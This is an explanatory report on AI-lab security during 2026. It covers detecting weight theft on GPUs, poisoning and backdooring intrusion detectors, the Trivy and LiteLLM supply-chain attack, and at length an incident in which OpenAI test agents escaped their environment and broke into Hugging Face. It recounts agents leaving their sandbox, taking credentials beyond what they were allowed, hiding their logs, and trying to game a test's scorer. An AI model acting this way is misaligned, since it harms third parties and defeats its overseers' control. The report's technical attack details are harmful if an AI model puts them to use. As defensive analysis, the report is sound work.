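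Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, measured power use and utilization during several activities on one type of GPU, NVIDIA's L40S. The GPU used about 45 watts when idle. A stand-in for training and a Rowhammer program both kept it fully busy, but the training stand-in used 349 watts and the Rowhammer program only 237, because it was mostly waiting for memory. Unusually low power use on a fully busy GPU could therefore be a useful warning on a shared workstation card.

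Copying weights was harder to recognise. The test program moved data from the GPU to main memory without doing any calculations, and power fell to 34 watts, less than when the GPU was idle. Very low power combined with outgoing data was distinctive, but neither was enough by itself, since ordinary use of a model also sends out data. A thief could avoid the low power reading by copying the weights while the GPU processed customers' requests. The data reading is also doubtful. It averaged 603 kilobytes a second, and at that rate a single one-gigabyte transfer would take nearly half an hour, yet the program made repeated transfers of that size in five minutes.

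Each activity in the study was one artificial program running alone. The "miner" performed the same kind of calculation as the training program, yet the GPU readings showed no activity, so they may not resemble those of real mining software. Benda and colleagues acknowledge that basic hardware monitoring may miss quiet data theft. They show that the activities look different in a laboratory but don't give a false-positive rate for a cluster where hundreds of researchers run whatever programs they choose.

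A more precise method checks each GPU program against a recording of how it normally behaves. *ShadowScope* (2025) does this with side-channel signals, the physical traces a program leaves as it runs, and breaks the recordings into pieces it can combine for different programs. A version with extra circuitry on the chip slowed programs by 4.6 percent. The method suits a service that runs the same model all day better than a research cluster, where new programs appear constantly and have no trusted recording.

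An attacker may also want to change the weights instead of copying them. *Rank-one model editing*, or ROME, is a research method for changing a particular fact in a language model by adjusting one of its tables of weights. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used it to attack a small model. A malicious Python library waited until the program had loaded the model, then edited the weights in GPU memory, and the model began giving a false answer about the Moon landing. The file on disk never changed, so it would have passed a hash check. The edit opened no files and started no new programs, so a monitor that watched only those activities had nothing to report.

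Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that links each instruction sent to the GPU to the line of Python that issued it. They say the sensor exposed the attack, and that they are developing a way to detect the changed weights themselves. This is a vendor's account of its own product on a small model, so it is better evidence that such an attack is possible than of how well the sensor would work on a busy cluster.

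For a model already in service, an operator could try the simpler method of hashing the weights in GPU memory every few minutes and comparing the result with one from a trusted copy. This could work because the weights shouldn't change while the model answers customers. During training, they change at every step, so there is no trusted copy to compare them with, and a detector would have to work out whether each change is one the training program should have made.

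## How can the detection tools themselves be compromised?

Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy does not help if an intruder has changed the copy or the comparison program. Every detector has weak points like this because it depends on the data it learns from, its own model and rules, the logs it reads, the machines it runs on, and the permissions it has.

| The detector depends on | What an attacker might do | What fails |
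|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supply hostile activity that looks normal | The detector later accepts similar activity |
| Its model and rules | Add an exception, or copy the model and practise against it | Chosen attacks raise no alarm, while everything else still works |
| Logs | Delete, delay or forge entries | A sound detector reaches the wrong conclusion |
| Machines and permissions | Run code with the detector's rights | The attacker can reach whatever the detector can reach |

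Losing control of a security tool's machines and permissions is often the most serious compromise, since the tool may have more access than any employee has. Monitoring software may run as root on every machine in a cluster. Logs can also contain secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that one of its logging features could record users' access keys in plain text, visible to anyone with permission to read the logs.

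### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, which led to the breach at Mercor, began with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a release.

In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured build job in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a token with broad permissions. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the break-in to `pull_request_target`, a setting that lets an outsider's proposed change start a job with access to the project's secrets. Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), it missed some that still worked.

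The attackers returned on 19 March. Many projects use a version label to tell GitHub which version of Trivy's scanning job to run, and anyone who controls Trivy's project can point that label at different code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to code that stole passwords, so projects ran it without changing anything. The code then carried out the normal scan, and users saw the results they expected. The attackers also published a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. Trivy's team identified the attack about three hours after it began, although some of the malicious code remained available until the next morning.

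LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without fixing its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that every step of the process shared one environment, which also held permanent passwords for publishing releases. They believe a compromised Trivy read those passwords during a scan. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI, and another, 1.82.8, thirteen minutes later. Neither version's malicious code appeared in LiteLLM's main source code.

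Both versions collected cloud passwords, access keys and other secrets. In 1.82.7, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, but in 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started. The 1.82.8 malware also started Python itself, so it kept launching new copies until the machine crashed. FutureSearch (2026) found the malware because of this bug, when a machine crashed after a plugin for the coding tool Cursor had automatically installed LiteLLM. Without the bug, the attack might have lasted much longer.

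The accounts disagree about how long people could install the two versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably better, since its staff blocked the packages and would know when they did so. As with the October release, neither download count measures the number of victims.

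FutureSearch also found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of the packages it needed.

Mercor is the best-known victim among AI companies. The Record reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data, and that Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the claim.

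Trivy also exposed organisations unconnected to LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the European Commission lost a cloud access key through Trivy on 19 March. The thief used the key to take about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The security company Mandiant estimated that the whole campaign affected more than 1,000 cloud-software environments, according to the headline of Hartman (2026) in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*.

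### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

An attacker can mislead an adaptive detector without breaking into it, by poisoning the data it learns from. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a detector that learned the main patterns in a network's traffic and flagged whatever didn't fit. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a moderate amount of poisoned data substantially improved an attacker's chance of escaping detection. The poisoned data had little effect on the researchers' alternative detector, which used statistics that extreme values can't easily distort.

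Suppose a simpler detector keeps an average of normal activity and flags any event further than a distance *r* from it. After each event it accepts, the detector moves the average 1/*n* of the way towards that event. An attacker who places every event just inside the limit, always on the same side, moves the average by about *r*/*n* each time. If *n* is 1,000 and nobody else is active, shifting the average by 5*r* takes about 5,000 events.

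A detector that gave equal weight to all past events would have a baseline that is harder to shift. If it started with 1,000 normal events, the same attack would take about 147,000 events, because each new event would shift the baseline less than the one before. But the detector would be equally slow to adapt to a legitimate change, such as a new backup service, and would raise false alarms in the meantime.

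Other people's activity also limits the attacker, because it pulls the average back. If the attacker supplies a share *v* of the events and the others stay centred on the original average, the faster detector's average settles, on average, at a distance

d = r × v / (1 − v)

from where it began. With a tenth of the events, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.11*r*, however long the attack lasts. According to the same survey, Kloft and Laskov proved bounds for detectors of this general kind and found that suitable outside constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

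This protection depends on what the detector counts as an event. In the earlier backup example, the detector learned from one total per night. Every total included the thief's data, so there were no clean nights to pull the average back, even though most of the traffic was legitimate.

Some detectors are hard to fool even when they keep learning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested autoencoders that monitored sensors in an industrial control system. Poisoning couldn't make them accept a large anomaly without also causing false alarms on normal data. Adding two related sensors prevented poisoning in three of the attacks. An attacker has to keep related readings consistent, which is difficult when physics connects them. The same might be true of power and temperature in a GPU cluster, but no physical law connects an employee's logins to the files they open.

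### Two attacks from 2026

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, studied a detector that is regularly updated to recognize new types of network attack. Training it only on new attacks would make it worse at detecting old ones, so each update also includes some stored examples of earlier attacks. On a standard collection of recorded traffic, this worked almost as well as training on everything at once.

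The researchers then assumed that an attacker could write to the store. When they gave every stored example a wrong label, accuracy fell from 99.95 percent to about 0.5 percent, which any operator would notice. They also tested a backdoor, which was much less obvious. They changed timing measurements in some stored examples and labelled those examples harmless, so that the detector would learn to ignore attacks with the same timing. Overall accuracy stayed above 97 percent, yet in six of nine tests an estimated 95 to 100 percent of attack traffic with that timing passed as harmless. In the other three tests, the estimation method broke down and gave impossible rates above 100 percent, so those tests show little about how well the attack worked.

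The problem was hard to see from accuracy alone, partly because about 77 percent of the traffic was harmless. The average F-score, which gives each type of traffic equal weight, fell from 0.996 to 0.893 in the most heavily poisoned test. An operator watching that score would have had some warning, although Ariffin and colleagues think the drop would be easy to dismiss as noise.

An attacker may need to poison very little training data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted effective backdoors in a network detector by poisoning 0.001 percent of its training data, or one record in 100,000. The detector's performance on clean data hardly changed. Timing measurements again made the best triggers, and an attacker can control them by sending traffic faster or slower.

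To find such a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues train a reference detector on a small set of trusted data. They then test how much they have to change each measurement before the suspect detector classifies an attack as harmless, and do the same for the reference detector. A large difference between the two results suggests poisoning. The comparison is needed because even clean detectors are very sensitive to some measurements. In one case, the poisoned measurement ranked 21st before the comparison and first after it. In another, it ranked a close second after the comparison. The method seems useful for narrowing a search, provided that the operator has some clean data.

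### Should a detector learn more slowly?

A detector that adapts quickly to new work also adapts quickly to a patient thief's activity, so an operator can't avoid poisoning just by choosing the right learning speed. Keeping old examples doesn't prevent poisoning either. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a detector that replays past activity to avoid forgetting it, and acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning.

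One partial defense is to be more selective about what the detector learns from. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) describes a system that learns only from traffic that stays stable over time and on which two models agree. Its tests used training data with 5 to 15 percent hostile traffic. The design is meant to make manipulation harder, but it isn't guaranteed to stop an attacker who changes their traffic slowly and convincingly.

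A laboratory could also let different checks adapt at different speeds. For example, a temperature detector could adjust itself after maintenance, while only a person could raise the limit on outgoing data. This seems better than using one speed for all of them, because a false temperature alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed theft of model weights is irreversible.

Some companies use a separate *drift detector* to identify when a detector's training data has become outdated. The drift detector needs its own security tests. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

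### Misleading logs and missed files

Language models that investigate alerts may also mistake text in a log for an instruction. An intruder can choose some of that text, such as a file name or the username in a failed login, and could use it to claim that the activity is an authorised test. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a tool that audits software for AI agents. The tool treats everything it examines as untrusted, so that hidden instructions are less likely to influence its findings.

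Nobody seems to have good figures for how often planted text fools a model that reads security logs. There is better evidence about missing log entries. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, most of the standard agents usually dismissed attack alerts when their searches found nothing, and an intruder could make those searches come back empty by deleting entries. A safer agent would investigate when entries from a busy machine are unexpectedly missing, and would need a human's approval to dismiss an alert about the weights.

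Scanners of model files also miss attacks. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised pickle files got past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. They also describe attacks built into the model's calculations, which a scanner that examines only pickle instructions won't find.

These examples show that scanners can fail but not how often they do. Measuring the failure rate would require a representative collection of malicious models, but the known ones are mostly those already caught. Nguyen and colleagues recommend safer default settings in the software that loads models, along with tools that check how a developer's code uses them. Safer defaults, such as PyTorch's list of approved functions, seem more dependable than scanners because they don't rely on recognising every way of disguising malicious code.

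### Protecting the detector

Logs are easier to trust if an intruder can't rewrite them unnoticed. One method gives each entry a hash computed from both its own text and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing one old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the machine keeping the log must regularly send the latest hash, and preferably the entries too, to a separate system that the machine's administrators can't alter. This protects the existing record, but an intruder can still write false entries from then on or stop the logging. The separate system should therefore raise an alarm when the entries stop.

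Updates to the detector need protection as well. CERT-EU recommends checking signatures on security tools. In Trivy's case, this could have exposed the redirected labels, because the attackers' code was unsigned and the original had GitHub's signature. Signatures are less reliable against malicious versions such as Trivy 0.69.4, which came from the project's own release system, as LiteLLM's October release did.

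Waiting a day before installing new versions would have avoided Trivy 0.69.4 and both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was available for less than four hours. It wouldn't have protected projects that used Trivy's version labels, because the attackers changed the code behind old labels. Those projects needed to specify the exact hash of the code. A detector's list of known threats also needs to be updated quickly when a new attack appears, so an operator may want to delay changes to the program but not to the list.

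After each update, the operator can test the detector on recorded attacks that are kept out of its training data. In the backup example, the laboratory could require an alarm whenever 80 gigabytes leave in one night. After three weeks of theft, the detector's limit would have risen to about 91 gigabytes, so it would have failed the test. The thief would already have about a third of the file by then, so a stricter test would be better. Such tests catch gradual drift and wrong labels, but they can miss a backdoor because the operator doesn't know which trigger to include.

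People can also review the examples a detector is about to learn from. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting stored examples against tampering, searching them for anomalies and periodically rechecking their labels. Reviewers can't read millions of network records, so they might concentrate on the examples that would change the detector's decisions most. They should also know who labelled each example, since an attacker with an analyst's account could mark real alarms as false.

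After the March attack, LiteLLM also began running its security scans in a separate environment from publishing. This protects publishing passwords only if they are kept off the machine that runs the scans. On machines that GitHub provides, the malicious scanning job searched the memory of the program running the build for secrets, so leaving a password out of the scanner's settings wouldn't have helped if it was elsewhere on the same machine. Blocking unfamiliar internet addresses would have helped only partly, because the malware could also upload stolen data to a public project in the victim's own GitHub account.

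### Does each new tool make an attack easier?

LiteLLM might have kept its publishing passwords in March if it hadn't run a security scanner. This is a fair objection to adding more security tools, since each brings its own code, updates and permissions, and someone has to maintain it.

But Trivy didn't need those passwords to work. If LiteLLM had run it on a separate machine with no secrets, the attackers would have gained little more than a copy of source code that was already public. The objection is stronger for software that must run as root on every machine, because the operator can't isolate it that way. A laboratory should probably start with measurements it can collect from outside the machines, such as power use and network traffic, and add privileged software only where it would reveal something those measurements don't.

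The European Commission's case shows both the risk and the value of security tools. A thief obtained a cloud key through a security tool, and five days later separate monitoring raised alerts about suspicious use of the account and unusually heavy network traffic. The alerts came too late to prevent the data theft, but they let staff disable the stolen key the next day. Without them, the Commission might have learned of the theft only on 28 March, when a criminal group published the files.

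## What did the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 show?

In July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring was also late to pick up signs that AI agents had broken into the company's production systems. The agents had taken credentials, source code and some private data by the time staff cut them off. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Some of the models got out of their closed test environment and searched Hugging Face for ways to cheat on the test.

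Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

### How a dataset came to run code

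Hugging Face's servers open the datasets that people upload, for example to preview the first few rows. The programs that do this, called dataset workers, therefore routinely handle files from strangers. They also held passwords for other parts of the company's systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset on 10 July, all with permission to upload files. At 04:35 UTC the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to another file for its contents, and this one pointed to `/proc/self/environ`, where Linux lists the settings of the program reading it. Three minutes later, a worker process opened the dataset and returned its own settings, including passwords, as if they were rows of data.

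Hugging Face limited where a dataset could fetch data from. But according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), noze's summary of the post-mortem, the limit applied only to internet addresses, and this file was on the worker itself.

The HDF5 file exposed secrets without running any code. The agents' other route used fsspec, a Python library for reading data from many kinds of storage. Fsspec accepts a list giving the file, position and length of each piece of a dataset, and the list can include templates written in Jinja, which chat templates also use. Hugging Face's workers processed these templates without a sandbox. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an agent put Python code in place of a position, and a worker ran a command for it at 16:07 UTC on Saturday. Unlike the malicious models on the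 site, this attack didn't need a user to download anything.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both routes as ways to run code, but the later accounts agree that only the template allowed this. This matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because preventing datasets from running any code would not have protected the passwords.

The agents then installed a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds, it fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A monitor that checked only destinations would have shown a Hugging Face machine communicating with Hugging Face. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

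### From one worker to the source code

After that, the agents advanced mostly by collecting credentials, many of which led to others.

| What the agents obtained | What it gave them |
|---|---|
| A machine's temporary cloud credentials | The machine's identity, which they used to request more tokens |
| A shared credential for reaching clusters | Administrator rights beyond the cluster where they started |
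| The key that signs internal identity tokens | Tokens they made themselves, which Hugging Face's systems accepted |
| A VPN key | A connection to the internal network from outside |
| Credentials for a GitHub app | Permission to read and change private source code |
| Database, cloud-storage and staff-messaging credentials | Access to further internal systems |

The shared credential probably did the most damage. It belonged to a tool for connecting to the company's Kubernetes clusters, and a setup mistake had put the tool's account in `system:masters`, the Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. The agents had the credential by 22:43 UTC on Saturday, less than seven hours after their first command. The setup mistake was an ordinary one that a human intruder could also have found. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face concludes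 that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", since agents can try far more paths and quickly replace the ones that fail.

Late on Sunday, the agents used the VPN key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's internal network. The machine ran a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and the agents had taken it over days earlier to use as a base. Less than two hours after connecting, they were downloading Hugging Face's private source code from four repositories.

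The two companies describe the extent of this access differently. According to Noze's summary, the shared credential gave full control of several clusters. OpenAI says the agents first used it to take a read-only inventory of one cluster, but that they reached administrator or machine-level access on several within 13 hours of running their first code.

### What did the agents take and change?

Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to ExploitGym, the hacking test OpenAI was running, or to a related test, CyberGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this from the post-mortem, along with the statement that the only customer records involved were technical data about searches. OpenAI's report describes a 731-megabyte private file that agents downloaded from a user's account.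 The security training organisation SANS reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken, which can be right only if "user data" excludes datasets like these.

The agents also read an internal database but did not write to it, according to noze, and Hugging Face's records of network traffic rule out a bulk copy.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. However, OpenAI says the agents put private data into a public dataset repository but does not say who owned the repository. If the owner was one of the users whose tokens had leaked, that user might reasonably call this tampering.

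A more important disagreement concerns the source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, branches or alterations to its automated build jobs. OpenAI says agents modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to change the code, and triggered a build job that contacted an outside address. The proposal never reached a release, and the branch no longer exists. Both accounts could be accurate if Hugging Face was describing what remained afterwards. But code can do harm in a build job even if nobody accepts the change. LiteLLM's attacker, for example, used such jobs to steal engineers' tokens.

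The clean models and packages are only weak evidence that Hugging Face could have kept out a saboteur, because these agents were seeking help with a test. An attacker with the same access trying to plant a backdoor in a popular package would have had good reason to try much harder.

### An alarm that woke nobody

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage the signals from its security tools, and the model helped detect the intrusion. Several tools reacted, including one that watches running programs and one that collects logs, and Hugging Face says it found the compromise by connecting their signals.

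ZenML adds that the system then gave the case the wrong severity rating and didn't alert the person on call. Noze's account is slightly different, saying that the evidence was never put together while the attack was under way. In both accounts, the tools had detected something but nobody acted quickly enough.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first signal, so the delay is hard to measure. The first passwords leaked on Saturday morning, and the agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after staff had cut the agents' network access. Those 58 hours include the time before anyone noticed and the time it took to respond. If the system had alerted somebody on Saturday evening, they would have had more than a day to prevent the theft of the source code.

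The breach is better evidence than a laboratory test that a language model can pick out a real attack, because nobody had prepared the alerts as a test. But Hugging Face's disclosure gives no false-positive rate, and it isn't clear whether a fixed rule would have caught the agents sooner. The agents were also unusually noisy, and a patient employee copying one file through a valid account would leave far fewer signals.

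### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the machine at Modal. Its investigators matched the commands in those logs to records from the dataset workers and other systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. According to Noze's daily totals, 7,677 of the actions (44 percent) took place on that Saturday.

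The agents had made much of the data in the logs unreadable by compressing it, splitting it into pieces and scrambling it with XOR, an operation that combines each byte with a byte from a key. Applying the same key again restores the original, and the agents had left the key scattered through the logs. Hugging Face used a language model to recover the key and decode the data. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually found, so replacing only the credentials from that search would have left the other three-quarters working.

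The language model also helped build the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, though that is its own estimate and not a timed comparison. OpenAI had its own records of what the agents did, and its report supports the main outline of Hugging Face's account. But OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

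Hugging Face could learn less about who was behind the commands. The summary that Schneier quotes refers to a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, could read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 700 agents took part and conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

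### Why Hugging Face used its own model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which noze and ZenML identify as Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Two months later, US agencies accused the model's developer, Z.AI, and other Chinese companies of distilling American models.

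Hugging Face says a second advantage was that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. This can be true only of the work with GLM-5.2, because the blocked requests had already reached the outside providers. The company doesn't say whether those requests contained credentials.

A provider can solve part of this problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack. Even an approved user would have to send the evidence to another company, which in this case could have been the one whose agents carried out the attack.

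Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test a model before an incident that they can run on their own machines, and says it isn't arguing against safety filters. The advice seems sound, and it may apply to detection as well as investigation. If a triage system depends on an outside model, a filter might block its request because the log it sends contains a real attack. A small laboratory may not have the hardware to run a large model, but it could at least find out in advance whether its usual provider will analyse malicious code.

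### OpenAI's earlier warnings

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving the identities of an internal service. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

They didn't yet connect the alert to Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had already contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. The technical report dates that contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

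OpenAI had received warnings before the breach too. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a hidden message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the hacking tests but decided not to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later.

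OpenAI's tools had therefore detected parts of the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. As at Hugging Face, the larger failure was in judging how serious the signals were. A more sensitive detector might not have helped if staff had treated its alerts the same way.

OpenAI also had a system that monitors the reasoning its models write before they act, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

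### Which fix would have stopped which step?

| Step in the attack | Fix | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the test environment | Remove the package service they exploited from these environments and restrict outgoing connections | OpenAI |
| Tests continue despite warnings | Monitor the reasoning of its more capable models in tests where they use tools; pause if staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI |
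| A worker opens a malicious dataset | Close both routes and stop processing templates in dataset settings | Hugging Face |
| A worker obtains its machine's cloud credentials | Block access to the service that hands them out | Hugging Face |
| One credential opens several clusters | Give each cluster separate credentials | Hugging Face |
| Agents start programs with excessive rights | Tighten the rules on what may run in a cluster | Hugging Face |
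| Stolen tokens work from an outside machine | Flag tokens that appear in unexpected places and restrict which networks can use them | Hugging Face |
| An alarm at the weekend gets no response | Alert a responder to serious signals within minutes, on any day | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face also replaced its credentials and, according to SANS, rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. These steps should stop anyone from returning with a stolen key or a program left behind, though they wouldn't have interrupted the original attack. OpenAI encrypted the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the attack and restricted access to them.

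The fixes that limit what an intruder can do after getting in probably matter more than the ones that close the two dataset routes. On the same Saturday, an agent found another flaw in how the workers read HDF5 files, which let it see a small part of a worker's memory. A service that opens strangers' files will probably have more such flaws. If each cluster has its own credentials, the next flaw should expose much less.

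Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, but not how well the fixes work. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. Wijk and colleagues spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their review didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. For Hugging Face, noze noted after the July post-mortem that there was still no independent forensic confirmation.

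## How well protected are the leading AI developers now?

Anthropic doesn't claim that it could stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing its models. According to rud.is, the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) can currently do so. Almost everything the public knows about these companies' security comes from the companies themselves, which have good reasons to leave out details that would help an attacker.

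### What each company promises

Anthropic applies its stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that could really help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In February, Anthropic said it had built these safeguards to protect model weights from theft by most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They were not meant to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

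Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions counts as sophisticated. Controls such as two-person approval would still hinder that engineer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they would be enough. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so Anthropic's stated aim seems to fall short of SL3, even though it covers the syndicates.

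| Developer | Stated target | Attackers excluded | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Stop most non-state attackers from stealing ASL-3 weights | States, about ten state-level groups, insiders with access to systems that process weights | Says it broadly follows SOC 2 and ISO 27001; a METR employee tested its monitoring of AI agents |
| OpenAI (2026) | Protect weights and data with layered controls | None named | SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification, external security tests |
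| Google DeepMind (2025 plan) | SL2 for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties | None named, but SL2 isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders | None mentioned by Nevo |

The OpenAI entry comes from the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, screens staff and restricts outgoing connections by default. These measures are similar to much of Anthropic's list, but OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they are meant to stop, so readers can't tell whether it is aiming for stronger or weaker protection than Anthropic.

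Outside audits don't establish how well protected the developers are either, because a company could pass them and still lose its model weights to a persistent intelligence agency. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification means that a company manages information security in an organised way.

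The Google entry comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay by Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports. The entry describes Google's plan for one kind of dangerous capability, and doesn't show what Google has achieved since. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which is hard to enforce. Chinese developers such as Z.AI publish the weights of many of their best models. They don't need to keep those weights secret, but they still have to stop people tampering with them, and they may have unreleased models and training methods to protect.

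### The hardening of April 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons: its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, its employees were using far more AI agents than its older monitoring could handle, and it was adding new machines faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them.

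The company set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so any outside connection needs advance permission. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired some old systems and recorded more of what happens on its machines.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. These changes are better evidence of effort than a list of controls would be, but Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or any test of the result.

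Anthropic says the effort also overlooked security tests of its models, above all those run by outside firms, and Claude models broke into real systems during such tests in July. A supplier caused a different problem in April. According to rud.is, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. The key let them use models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, although they never reached the weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

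In the August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls on model weights and didn't say which six. Zvi, an independent blogger, credits the company with disclosing much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, but notes that his praise assumes it hasn't left out the worst.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines to that goal, because it is building more data centres of its own.

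### OpenAI takes training offline

OpenAI made its changes in stages, mostly after its models had reached outside systems. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) connects the change to an unreleased model that had accessed such systems during internal hacking tests. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any such run.

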